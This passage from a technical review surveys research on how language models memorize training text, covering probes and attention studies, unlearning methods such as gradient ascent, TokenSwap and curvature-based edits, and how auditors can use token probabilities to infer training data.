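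Most of the memorized passages were cases of recitation at every model size. The share that were cases of recollection rose from 4.5% in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest, which has 12 billion parameters.

These categories depend on the text and the number of copies, not on what happens inside the model. In *Guess or Recall?* (2026), Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier tested whether the categories correspond to different patterns of attention. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, which show how much information it takes from each. The weights for a 64-token passage form a 64-by-64 grid. Dentan and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition, to sort these grids into the three categories plus non-memorized text.

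Each category's score is its F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the passages in the category and is usually right when it assigns a passage to it. Among the original categories, recollection had the lowest F1, at 64.7%. The classifiers assigned about 18% of recollection passages to reconstruction.

Dentan and colleagues then tried other ways of dividing the passages. The best one had three groups, which they call guessed, recalled and non-memorized, and its lowest F1 was 89.0%. Having fewer groups to sort explains only part of the improvement. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 100, the old four-group division scores about 53 and the new one about 84.

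### What "guessed" means

A passage is classified as guessed if it repeats itself, counts upwards, or has enough overlap between its prefix and suffix, using a threshold of 0.5 on ROUGE, a standard measure of shared wording. These rules don't test whether a model could complete the passage without having seen it, although the name suggests that it could. A repetitive licence with a thousand copies in the training data would therefore be classified as guessed, even if the model had memorized it thoroughly.

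Attention patterns also show this overlap. When a suffix repeats part of the prefix, some attention heads link each repeated token to its earlier occurrence, and these links form a diagonal line across the attention grid. The classifier can assign such a passage to the guessed group by finding the line, but a program could do the same by comparing the prefix with the suffix, without using the model. Success on this group therefore shows that attention reveals repetition, but leaves open whether the model would have been as confident without training on the passage.

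The overlap rule made little difference. When Dentan and colleagues left it out and kept only the rule for repeating and counting templates, the lowest F1 was still 87.7%. Most of the improvement seems to come from no longer separating passages by their number of copies. But diagonal lines could still help with the templates, since many of those also repeat earlier text.

This problem is less severe for the distinction between recalled and non-memorized text. The classifiers mistook only about 4% of recalled passages for non-memorized ones, and about 7% for guessed ones. But the non-memorized passages were all passages the model had failed to continue correctly, so the classifiers might be detecting that the model is about to succeed, whatever the reason.

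Dentan and colleagues also conclude that recollection is not a separate mechanism, which fits Huang and colleagues' findings on rare passages. But a classifier's failure is weaker evidence than its success. These classifiers could have missed a difference because they combined all the attention heads in each layer and ignored the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each position separately and also store information.

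### How confidence builds up across layers

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) tried to find where in the network recall happens. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, they used text that is hard to complete without having memorized it, such as "think outside the" (box). They removed idioms of fewer than four words and those whose last word was easy to guess from part of the phrase, such as "go back to the drawing board", leaving 814 idioms. If a model completed an idiom correctly, they counted it as memorized.

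Researchers tracked how each prediction developed by calculating token probabilities from the model's internal state after every layer. In GPT-2 and in BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, predictions for memorized idioms developed in two phases. In the lower layers, the right word rose from thousands of places down the ranking to near the top, but its probability stayed close to zero. In the upper layers, its probability rose sharply, to more than 0.6 on average.

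Switching off most of the feed-forward activity in the early layers of GPT-2 often changed the word the model predicted. Doing the same in the upper layers rarely changed the word and mainly reduced its probability. Much of a token's final confidence therefore seems to arise after the model has selected the token.

Haviv and colleagues compared these idioms with random Wikipedia text and with idioms that the models got wrong. In both comparison sets, the probability rose gradually and ended at about 0.2. A sharp rise in the upper layers could therefore be typical of any confident prediction, including "rain" after a mention of an umbrella. To rule this out, they would have needed to include predictable text with a final probability above 0.6 in the comparison.

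Two other results from the same paper suggest that the layers provide information about memorization beyond the output probability. Simple classifiers that used a word's rank and probability across the layers separated memorized from non-memorized predictions with 77% to 85% accuracy, better than classifiers that used only the final output. The pattern also appeared for 786 factual statements that GPT-2 completed correctly, where the average probability reached 0.62 and then fell to 0.21 in the last two layers, about the same as for the Wikipedia text. It probably fell because most of the statements had several acceptable endings. The earlier layers therefore showed a sign of recall that the final confidence did not.

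*MemLens* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to test questions that may have leaked into training data. It tracks how the probabilities of number tokens change as a model answers mathematics problems, because perplexity-based methods work poorly when the leak is indirect.

### A head that looks for rare words

Evidence from longer passages also points to the lower layers. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. They found 442 passages for which greedy decoding reproduced all 50 tokens of the suffix, and compared them with 12,422 for which it reproduced at most the first 10.

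Stoehr and colleagues calculated gradients, which measure how much a small change to each parameter would change the loss on a passage. The largest gradients were in lower layers for memorized passages than for other passages. One attention head in a low layer stood out, and it attended mainly to the rarest words in the prefix, such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". The researchers suggest that the model might use a passage's rare words to identify it and look up the rest. In one case, replacing "email" with a random token reduced the number of matching tokens by 45, although the word came about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix.

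But this head does not specifically detect recall. Stoehr and colleagues measured its preference for rare words across their whole collection, most of which the model had not memorized. The memorized passages were also unusual, and included newsletter sign-up notices, a baseball trademark statement and web page code. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of these passages were code. They think the lower layers' role in Stoehr and colleagues' results reflects regular syntax, because in their own experiments those layers mattered most for guessed passages and the final layers mattered most for recalled ones. All of Stoehr and colleagues' passages came from the training data, so they can't show how the model processes new code that is equally predictable.

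A passage's sensitivity to changes in the prefix is not a simple sign of memorization either. Stoehr and colleagues found that changing one token of the prefix disrupted memorized continuations less, on average, than non-memorized ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, seem to have found the opposite in Pythia models, where damaging the prefix lowered a 0-to-1 memorization score by 0.6 for memorized passages and only 0.01 for others. But the score measures agreement with the training text, so it could barely fall for a passage that the model couldn't reproduce in the first place. They also changed up to 15 of every 16 tokens, rather than a single token.

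### Probes for memorization

In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) achieved the highest reported accuracy with probes trained on the internal activity of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Slonski started with 100 texts, such as famous speeches, Bible passages and licences, and counted them as memorized because the model was very confident in the right words. Slonski then paired each with a text of similar style and length that the model had not memorized, such as a less famous speech.

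Many individual values in the network differed between the two groups. Among the values in the state that each layer passes to the next, the one that best separated the groups tracked confidence in general. It was low whenever the model predicted the next token with high confidence, whether because of memorization, repetition or factual knowledge. A classifier could therefore score well on this comparison by measuring confidence alone.

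Slonski knew about this problem and added examples of repetition, factual knowledge and pattern matching to the non-memorized group when choosing which value to rely on. Slonski chose a single neuron in the tenth layer, used it to label two million tokens from a large collection of web text, and trained probes on those labels. The probes were 99.9% accurate, but this figure mainly measures their agreement with the neuron. Accuracy was still close to 100% on a separate set of memorized and non-memorized texts of the same kinds.

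The probes were best at distinguishing recall from copying. Slonski took speeches the model had memorized and put other versions of each speech before it. The table shows the average last-layer scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a memorization probe and a similar probe trained to detect repetition.

| Text placed before the memorized speech | Memorization score | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|
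| None | 98.6 | 2.5 |
| Five versions rewritten with synonyms | 47.2 | 44.6 |
| Five exact copies | 40.8 | 100 |

The target words are the same in every row, and the model can predict them well with or without the copies. But its internal activity changes when it can copy the words from the prompt. Token probabilities alone would show little of this change.

The memorization probe also responded to the kind of text around a passage. When Slonski placed five memorized speeches before an unmemorized one, the score for the unmemorized speech's first 20 tokens rose from 0 to 25, although the model's predictions hardly changed. Adding "Here is a passage from the Bible" raised the score in the early layers, but the effect nearly disappeared by the last layer. The probe therefore seems to detect, in part, whether a text resembles the kind that models memorize.

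The probe also made errors on stock phrases. Slonski examined 1,000 sequences that the probe had marked as memorized but the model predicted badly (average token probability below about 0.14). Most were memorized templates with a few variable details, such as a name. But 18% were short disclaimers or invitations such as "Click here to", which Slonski does not consider memorized. Because this check covered only badly predicted sequences, it would have missed any stock phrase that the model predicted confidently and the probe wrongly marked as memorized.

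To reduce these errors, Slonski trained another probe to give lower scores to tokens with a higher loss. The average score for the wrongly marked tokens fell from 0.91 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the new labels make token confidence part of the definition of memorization, so this probe is even less suited to separating the two.

Slonski also adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress whatever the memorization probe was detecting. In Martin Luther King's line about children who will "one day live in a nation", the model no longer predicted "nation" with near certainty. It gave "house" a probability of 22%, "place" 11% and "world" 6%. These look like the predictions of a model trained on English but not on the speech. On average, the adjustment hardly affected text that the model had not memorized. If the method is reliable, it could provide a baseline for general competence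 without retraining. To check it, researchers would have to compare the adjusted model with one trained without the speech.

### The comparison that is missing

Pairs of models like those of Huang and colleagues could provide a better test. Suppose a treatment model gives two tokens in a memorized passage a probability of 0.95 each, while the control model gives one of them 0.93 and the other 0.001. The treatment model could have predicted the first token without training on the passage, but would have been very unlikely to produce the second. If a probe could tell such tokens apart in passages it was not trained on, that would be good evidence that internal activity reveals the source of confidence as well as its level. Huang and colleagues had predictable tokens like the first, but left them out of their later analysis to concentrate on recall.

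Even this comparison would be imperfect, because the model might both recall and predict a predictable token. It would help to add tokens that the model predicts with equal confidence in passages it has not seen.

The test matters most for single tokens and short phrases, because sequence probability already gives strong evidence of memorization for long, distinctive passages. A name or phone number may be only a few tokens long, so a probe that could identify whether the model's confidence comes from recall or prediction would add much more information there.

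It is also unclear how well these methods transfer to other models. Haviv and colleagues found their two phases in four models from two families, and Dentan and colleagues found that the same three groups were the best division for each of three sizes of Pythia. But neither result shows that a classifier trained on one model would work on another. Slonski expects the probes to need adjusting for other models. The models in these experiments were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and trained only to predict text. Stoehr and colleagues warn that models trained further as assistants may memorize in entirely different ways.

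## Can confidence pick out what to remove?

Confidence alone can't pick out what to remove from a model. A model that has memorized a passage is usually confident in nearly every word of it, and most of those words are ordinary English that it needs elsewhere. Researchers have had more success by estimating how confident the model would have been if it hadn't been trained on the passage, or by learning which words they can suppress without harming the model. Even then, assigning the passage a low probability after removal doesn't show that the information is gone.

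Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned particular content. Training a new model without that content is certain to achieve this, but it is rarely practical. Pretraining Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards, took Meta about 184,000 GPU hours.

### One sentence, word by word

Suppose a model has memorized the invented sentence "Ilse Varnhagen works as a lighthouse keeper on Stroma", and Varnhagen wants it removed. The table compares the model's confidence in each word after "works" with the confidence it would have had without training on the sentence.

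| Next word | Confidence now | Confidence without the sentence | What the word contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| as | 0.99 | 0.70 | Grammar |
| a | 0.99 | 0.90 | Grammar |
| lighthouse | 0.97 | 0.0002 | Her job |
| keeper | 0.99 | 0.95 | The end of a common phrase |
| on | 0.96 | 0.25 | The wording of this sentence |
| Stroma | 0.96 | 0.0001 | Her home |

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses training by adjusting the parameters to make the target text less likely. If the developer applies it to every word with a confidence above 0.95, all six words become less likely. The model gets worse at writing "a" after "works as" and "keeper" after "lighthouse", whoever the sentence is about. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example of a line in which Harry Potter introduces himself. Penalizing "Harry" after "My name is" would mostly make the model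 unlearn what "my name is" means.

If the developer instead spares every confident word to protect the grammar, nothing changes, and the model can still reveal Varnhagen's job and home. Choosing a narrower range of confidence doesn't help either, since "on" and "Stroma" are both at 0.96. Only the third column separates the two specific words from the rest, and even that column has to be read with care, because confidence in "on" rose a lot when the model memorized the wording, although the word gives no information about Varnhagen.

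TOFU is a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers train a model on all the answers and then try to remove those about some of the authors. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) used TOFU to test whether confidence ranks the words that carry the facts above the other words in the same answer. The model was confident in the facts but even more confident in the grammar around them, so the AUC was 0.33, where guessing would give 0.5.

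Reversing the ranking, so that low confidence marks the facts, gives an AUC of about 0.67. This depends on the model being slightly less confident in the facts than in the grammar. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Llama model gave the fact-bearing words in TOFU an average probability of 0.957 before unlearning. If a model had memorized a passage more thoroughly, the remaining gap could disappear.

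### Lowering what extra training raises

Nobody can fill in the third column for a real model without retraining it. Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, approximated it in 2023 by going in the opposite direction. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B further on the Harry Potter books and related text, which gave them a "reinforced" model that was even more inclined to write about Hogwarts. Then they compared the scores that the two models gave each possible next token before the softmax:

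generic score = original score − α × max(0, reinforced score − original score)

Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. Suppose the text reads "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw", and the original model gives "Ron" a score of 10 and "her" a score of 7. The reinforced model raises "Ron" to 12 and leaves "her" unchanged. The generic score for "Ron" is then 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, while "her" stays at 7 and becomes the top choice. They trained the original model to predict such generic choices in place of the real next words.

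The formula has a weakness on text the model has memorized best. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model already put almost 100% of its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione", so further training could hardly raise it. The reinforced model might also just rank "Hermione" above "Ron", in which case the formula makes "Hermione" less likely and "Ron" more likely.

Eldan and Russinovich therefore also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions from the books with neutral substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They used the model's predictions on the text with these substitutions as the starting point for the formula. The difference in scores by itself did nothing on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. The substitutes alone could remove as much as the two methods combined, but they reduced the model's general ability more.

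With both ingredients, a score for how readily the model continued prompts with Harry Potter material fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The probability that "magic" would follow "Harry Potter studies" dropped from 0.22 to zero, while that of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 57.7% to 55.7%. The final fine-tuning took about one hour of GPU time.

Later tests found that much knowledge of the books remained. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked the published model trivia questions about the books. The model answered short questions slightly better than the original Llama 2 did and nearly as well on questions with two options. The method had trained it not to continue stories in a Harry Potter style, which is a different skill from answering questions. Its familiarity with English mythology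 and the production of the films had also dropped, so the unlearning was both incomplete and too broad.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), the study that introduced Min-K%, split the first four books into about 1,000 passages and found 188 whose Min-K% score had changed by less than about 15%. Perplexity, which averages over all the words, flagged none. The researchers gave the model the first 200 words of each of these 188 passages and sampled 20 continuations. GPT-4 rated 5.3% of the continuations at least 4 out of 5 for similarity to the real story.

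Some of the model's answers still contained the correct fact but no longer the correct title. One placed the dragon that guards the vaults at Gringotts Bank in "the Harry Roper series", which doesn't exist. The dragon could be a guess, since dragons guard treasure in many stories, but the model also correctly named Hagrid's giant spider, "Aragog", which is not easy to guess. Neither of these tests included a model that had never been trained on the books, so the scores don't show exactly how much knowledge of them was left.

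### Choosing which tokens to penalize

More recent methods usually keep gradient ascent or something like it, but apply it to selected tokens or give each token a weight. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, select tokens with two assistant models. In one version, the first assistant trains on all the data and the second only on the data to be kept. A token counts as a target if their probabilities for it differ by more than a threshold:

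|p₁(token) − p₂(token)| > γ

This directly estimates the gap between the second and third columns in the lighthouse table. With a threshold of 0.5, it would select "lighthouse" and "Stroma", but also "on". The assistants can be very simple. One version just counts short word sequences and takes up about 20 megabytes.

On a benchmark of BBC news articles, the counting version reduced a score for reciting the target articles from 0.56 to 0.02, and a score for answering questions about them from 0.64 to 0.01. But the score for articles the model was supposed to remember also fell, from 0.55 to 0.20. Gradient ascent on every token, combined with ordinary training on the retained articles, reduced that score to 0.17, so token selection helped little here. The benefit was clearer on TOFU, where a measure of retained knowledge fell from 0.46 to 0.44 with token selection and to 0.39 without it.

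Koh and colleagues weight each token by the entropy of the model's whole prediction. Two tokens with the same confidence can have very different entropies, because entropy also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability. If the correct token has probability 0.9 and one alternative has the other 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If the other 0.1 is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the entropy is about 1.50 nats. Names and jobs tend to have many more plausible alternatives than grammatical words do.

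Entropy can therefore add information when confidence is moderate, but it adds less as confidence approaches 1. At a confidence of 0.99, entropy can only be between 0.06 and 0.17 nats. Evidence that entropy works better than confidence is mixed. Koh and colleagues found that entropy identified the fact-bearing words better than low confidence did, by at least 0.06 in AUC. Yüce and colleagues, who used different labels, found the two about equal.

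Yüce and colleagues target a token if the model can become worse at predicting it without becoming worse on the text it should retain. Suppressing "Stroma" after Varnhagen's name barely affects the model's performance elsewhere, while suppressing "keeper" after "lighthouse" harms it. To find targets, they train a simple scorer on the model's internal states rather than relying on token probabilities, and they alternate between updating the scorer and the model during unlearning.

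They compared this scorer with earlier signals on TOFU, using labels from *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), which divides each target text into unwanted words and general ones.

| Signal used to find the fact-bearing words | AUC |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.33 |
| Wan and colleagues' model comparisons, and a probability cut-off | 0.54 to 0.63 |
| Low confidence, high entropy, or being a noun | 0.67 to 0.68 |
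| Yüce and colleagues' learned score | 0.75 |

Comparing two models did worse than looking for nouns, probably because the labels mark only facts, while a comparison marks everything that training on the passage changed, including words like "on" in the lighthouse sentence. A publisher who wants a model to stop reciting a book might prefer the comparison, while someone who wants her address removed would prefer the labels.

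With the learned scores, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 95.2% of its score on the TOFU facts to be removed and 3.5% of its score on the others. The TOFU scores use the worst case across reworded questions, so a model can't pass just by avoiding the original wording. The model's score on the MMLU exam fell from 66.6% to 66.5%. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, a smaller Microsoft model lost 81.4% of what it should forget but also 22.7% of what it should retain. Removal is probably harder for real people than for TOFU's invented authors because real people appear in a lot of text that nobody has listed. All of these results come from single runs graded by another language model.

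Finding the right tokens is only part of the problem. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Yüce and colleagues tried plain gradient ascent with perfect labels. It removed only 47.4% of the target score and cost 7.9% of the retained score. With the same labels and a different loss for each target token, the figures were 90.2% and 3.9%. That loss is

loss = p^β × log p

where p is the model's current confidence in the token. Plain gradient ascent minimizes log p, which has no lower limit, so it goes on pushing after the token has become improbable and damages the model in the process. The modified loss reaches its minimum at p = e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 if β is 1 and lower if β is smaller. A method that used this kind of brake and no information about which tokens mattered did slightly better overall than plain gradient ascent with perfect labels. Confidence seems to be more useful for deciding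 when to stop than for deciding where to start.

### Preventing recitation in training or in the output

A developer can also try to keep a model from memorizing passages. Removing duplicate documents before training helps, as Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Beyond the Black Box*, but near-duplicates are hard to catch. The goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves a fraction 1/k of the tokens out of the training loss. A fixed rule based on the preceding words decides which tokens to skip, so the same tokens are skipped in every exact copy of a passage. When the model later tries to recite the passage, it has to guess the skipped tokens, and one wrong guess can make the rest of its output diverge from the original.

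The goldfish loss skips tokens regardless of whether they belong to specifics such as names and numbers. With k = 4, it would skip about 12 tokens in a 50-token passage, and some of those would be "the" or "of". The model would still train on about three-quarters of the names and numbers. The experiments with damaged copies also suggest that a model can fill the gaps from other versions of the passage.

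A group led by EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre used the goldfish loss to pretrain Apertus, a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters released in 2025. According to their technical report, this strongly reduced verbatim recall without hurting performance on ordinary tasks.

Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025), in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, change a model's output probabilities without changing the model itself. Their method, TokenSwap, runs the main model alongside a second one that is small enough to have memorized very little. For 110 common grammatical words, such as "the", "in" and "which", it replaces the main model's probabilities with the small model's, scaled so that the combined probability of these words stays the same. All other words keep their original probabilities.

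Suppose that after "lighthouse keeper" in Varnhagen's sentence, the main model gives the 110 words a total probability of 0.98, almost all of it on "on". The small model gives them a total of 0.70, with 0.20 on "on" and 0.40 on "in". After the swap, "on" has a probability of 0.98 × 0.20 ÷ 0.70 = 0.28 and "in" has 0.56, so greedy decoding picks "in". The listed words make up about 23% of ordinary web text, so a 50-word passage has about 12 places where the swap could change the memorized text. If the small model's choice matched the original word 70% of the time, the whole passage would be reproduced unchanged in only about 1% of cases.

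TokenSwap therefore works on the words that token-selective unlearning tries to spare. This is reasonable for stopping recitation, because recitation needs every word to be right and a small model can supply acceptable grammar. But it does not help Varnhagen, because "lighthouse" and "Stroma" are not on the list, so the model may well write that she "works as a lighthouse keeper in Stroma".

Prashant and colleagues tested the method on 184 passages that Pythia 6.9B was known to have memorized. The share that the model reproduced exactly fell from 65% to 6%. Its loss on general web text rose from 2.80 to 2.88, which means the average token probability fell by about 8%. For Llama 3 8B, that probability fell by about 13%.

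They also compared TokenSwap with models that Hans and colleagues had trained on 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times.

| Method | Passages reproduced exactly | Loss on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.80% | 3.435 |
| Goldfish loss, skipping 1 token in 32 | 2.55% | 3.441 |
| Goldfish loss, skipping 1 token in 4 | 0% | 3.495 |
| Ordinary training with TokenSwap | 0.10% | 3.443 |

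With the goldfish loss, the model never trains on the skipped tokens. TokenSwap, however, leaves the memorized passage in the main model's parameters, so anyone who can run that model alone can get the passage back.

### Separating memorized text in the weights

If a model stored memorized passages separately from general skills, a developer could delete the passages without consulting token probabilities. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a way to train such a model. Some neurons are shared by all training texts, while others are assigned to particular sequences and are active only when the model trains on those sequences. Training on other text tends to overwrite what the shared neurons have stored about a sequence, but the assigned neurons keep it because they are inactive at those times. After training, the developer can switch the assigned neurons off.

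In line with this, the loss on a repeated sequence went up and down less during training than in an ordinary model, because the assigned neurons kept the model from forgetting the sequence. The approach must be chosen before training starts, so it can't help with existing models. It also depends on recognizing repeated text. If every issue of the village newsletter had its own neurons, the shared neurons would be trained on the motto hundreds of times and would probably learn it.

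Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a separation between memorization and general competence in models that were already trained. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, the curvature is high in certain directions, because a small move along them disrupts the model's recitation. Those directions differ from passage to passage, so they look almost flat in an average over many texts, while directions that most texts rely on stay curved.

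Merullo and colleagues estimated this average curvature for OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. They then removed the flattest directions from parts of the feed-forward weights in three of the model's later layers. They needed no list of passages to delete, but they used memorized examples to choose which layers to edit. The share of memorized training passages that the model could recite fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a separate set of famous historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method that learns from a list of target passages did nearly as well on the training passages, reducing the share to 6.0%, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations.

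The edit had a cost. Perplexity on general text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, and some abilities fell along with recitation.

| Task | Performance after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

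In one school maths problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest either that a model of this size has memorized its arithmetic, or that precise calculation depends on directions that few other tasks use. Either way, the flat directions contain more than recited passages. Removing verbatim memorization this way also removes some factual recall, which a developer might want to keep.

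The method also can't remove a single passage, such as Varnhagen's sentence, because it acts on memorized text in general. Measuring curvature may not be essential either. A simpler edit, which discards the smallest components of the weights without measuring curvature, gave similar results on the 7-billion-parameter model (3.0% and 17.5%), though it removed fewer of the quotations from a smaller model.

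### When the output has many sources

Unlearning aims to reproduce a model that never saw the text the developer wants to remove. Such a model can sometimes complete the text anyway, and when it can, continued output after unlearning is not a failure. This definition partly accounts for claims that unlearning fails when a model's output comes from how common something is in general rather than from the target text.

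On TOFU, the right target probability after unlearning can be far from zero. When Koh and colleagues retrained a model without the data on a tenth of the authors, it still gave the fact-bearing words about those authors an average probability of 0.415. Many of these words must be guessable from the question or from the start of the same word, like the end of "optometrist" after "Opt". Their entropy-weighted method reached the same average, down from 0.957, while plain gradient ascent left it at 0.578. However, they chose the best settings using the retrained model, which a developer who needs unlearning won't have.

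Common content can also be harder to remove. In Merullo and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original. But they ordered the types of fact by a rough proxy for frequency, taken from an earlier model with different training data. The edit was also designed to remove anything that only a few texts rely on, so it was likely to spare common facts. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a method aimed at a common fact would perform.

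Eldan and Russinovich's result counts against the claim, because they suppressed content that is all over the internet. They did so partly by widening the target, adding a million tokens of invented blog posts, discussions and encyclopedia-style entries to the two million in the books. The damage to neighbouring subjects that Lynch and colleagues found may have been a side effect.

Developers should therefore decide what to remove based on why the content is common. If hundreds of newsletter issues print the same motto and the model has memorized it, the developer has to target every issue. If thousands of documents say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, removing one of them should leave the answer unchanged. The developer has nothing to remove when the model predicts "keeper" after "lighthouse". A proper test of the claim would vary how many sources state a fact, apply the same unlearning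 method each time, and compare the results with models retrained without those sources.

### What a low probability can hide

A low probability shows that the model is unlikely to produce a particular token in that context, but it may still produce the same information in another context or after a little more training. Lynch and colleagues tried several ways to bring back what the unlearned Harry Potter model had apparently lost. On their version of the familiarity score, it got 0.09, which was 77% below the original model's score. Its score rose when they put the opening lines of the first book or a short summary in the prompt, and also when they used prompts designed to get around a chatbot's restrictions.

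They then trained both models further on excerpts from the first three books, using either 800 sentences (about 1% of the series) or 8,000 (about 10%). After 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model scored close to the original's starting score, but the original still scored higher after the same training.

Quick relearning suggests that the unlearning hid the information without erasing it, but this experiment can't establish that. The retraining text, a tenth of the series, repeatedly mentions Ron, Hermione and Hogwarts, and using such names raises a model's familiarity score. A model that had never seen the books would also have improved, and Lynch and colleagues had no such model for comparison. Retraining on some chapters and then asking about facts that appear only in the others would be a more convincing test. On TOFU, where researchers can train a model without data on the target authors,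 they could measure how much faster the unlearned model learns that data than a model trained that way.

Lynch and colleagues' other evidence did not require retraining the model. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states to pick the right answer to two-option questions. On easy questions, the classifiers were as accurate with the unlearned model as with the original. Unlearning had sharply lowered the probabilities of Harry Potter words, but the internal states still contained the information that separates right answers from wrong ones on these questions.

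Unlearning can also push a probability too low. When Koh and colleagues removed 5% of the TOFU authors with plain gradient ascent, the average probability of the fact-bearing words fell to 0.309, below the 0.384 of a model never trained on those authors. Some of this drop was general damage, since the model also got worse at other tasks. But if a model gives "Stroma" a lower probability after Varnhagen's name than a model never trained on her does, it must still contain something that connects the two.

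## What can an audit conclude from token probabilities?

Token probabilities can show that a model has memorized particular passages if an auditor compares them with the probabilities of similar passages that the model can't have seen. They can rarely show that a document was missing from the training data, because training on most documents changes the probabilities too little to detect.

People use audits to answer different questions. An author may ask whether a developer used her book, and a court may ask whether the model holds a copy of it. A regulator may ask whether users could get someone's phone number from the model, and a customer may ask whether a high exam score reflects ability. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not help answer another.

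| Claim | Probability evidence that supports it | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The text was in the training data | The model gives it a higher probability than nearly all comparable unseen texts | The model may have trained on it without memorizing it |
| The model memorized the text | The same comparison | A different prompt or score might reveal it |
| A user could obtain the text | Its probability is high enough for it to appear within a realistic number of attempts | Better prompts or further training might bring it out |
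| A benchmark score reflects ability, not exposure | The published questions are no more probable than new, equally hard ones, and the model does as well on both | If the published questions are more probable, the model might still have answered them correctly without having seen them |

One comparison can be evidence of both exposure and memorization, since a model can't memorize text it never saw in some form. If the training data is public, searching it establishes exposure much better than measuring probabilities does.

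### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a small publisher suspects that a developer trained an open-weight model on its 2019 walking guide. The developer says the training data ends in December 2023. The numbers that follow are invented.

The auditor first writes down the whole procedure: the model version, 50-token prefixes and suffixes, sequence probability as the score, and a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooper and colleagues prove that their matched test keeps to its stated false-positive rate only if the auditor fixes these choices without looking at the scores. An auditor who tried several prefix lengths and reported the most striking result would have a false-positive rate above the stated 1%.

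She then draws 200 non-overlapping passages at random from the guide. She excludes the copyright notice, quotations and standard safety advice, because the model could have learned those from other books. Picking the best-known pages would make her more likely to find some memorization, but she could no longer estimate how much of the guide the model has memorized.

For controls, she takes 999 passages from walking guides published since 2024 and prepares them the same way. She checks them for reused text, since a new guide may reprint old route descriptions. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest control score. Suppose that score is 10⁻¹², which corresponds to an average token probability of about 0.58.

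Of the 200 passages, 31 score above the threshold. If the model had never seen the guide and the passages were otherwise like the controls, the auditor would expect about two. Allowing for luck in the choice of controls, she would probably still expect no more than three or four.

But all 200 passages come from the same book, and its author may write more predictably than other guidebook writers. To check, the auditor runs the test on 200 passages from each of 19 other recent guides that supplied no controls. If none of them has as many as 31 passages above the threshold, the suspected guide ranks first among 20, which gives a p-value of 0.05 for the book as a whole. This is much weaker evidence than the count of 31 seemed to provide, and strengthening it would require more books. A recent guide by the same author would be an especially useful comparison.

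Finally, she works out which passages someone could realistically extract. Four have a probability of at least 3 × 10⁻⁵, which gives each at least a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts.

She could write, "The model gives 31 of 200 randomly chosen passages a higher probability than about 99% of comparable passages published after its training. We would expect about two by chance. No other guide among 19 produced as many. This is evidence that the model has memorized parts of the guide, or of texts that closely copy it. Someone who already had the preceding text could probably extract four of the passages within 100,000 attempts. We cannot tell which copy of the guide the developer used, or whether the other 169 passages were in the training data."

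If only two passages had passed, she should write that the test found no evidence of memorization. She couldn't conclude that the developer didn't use the guide, because *Killer Instinct*, the thriller that Cooper and colleagues tested, was in Llama's training data and would have produced the same result.

### What access the auditor needs

This audit needs the probability of every token in a text the auditor supplies, including tokens the model would not have chosen. Anyone can calculate these for an open-weight model. Two 2026 papers describe the usual access to commercial models differently. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, assume that an interface gives log-probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens, which they call commercial practice. Nikolić, in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, writes that providers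 typically return only text. Access probably varies between providers and models, so an auditor has to check what is available for the exact version being tested.

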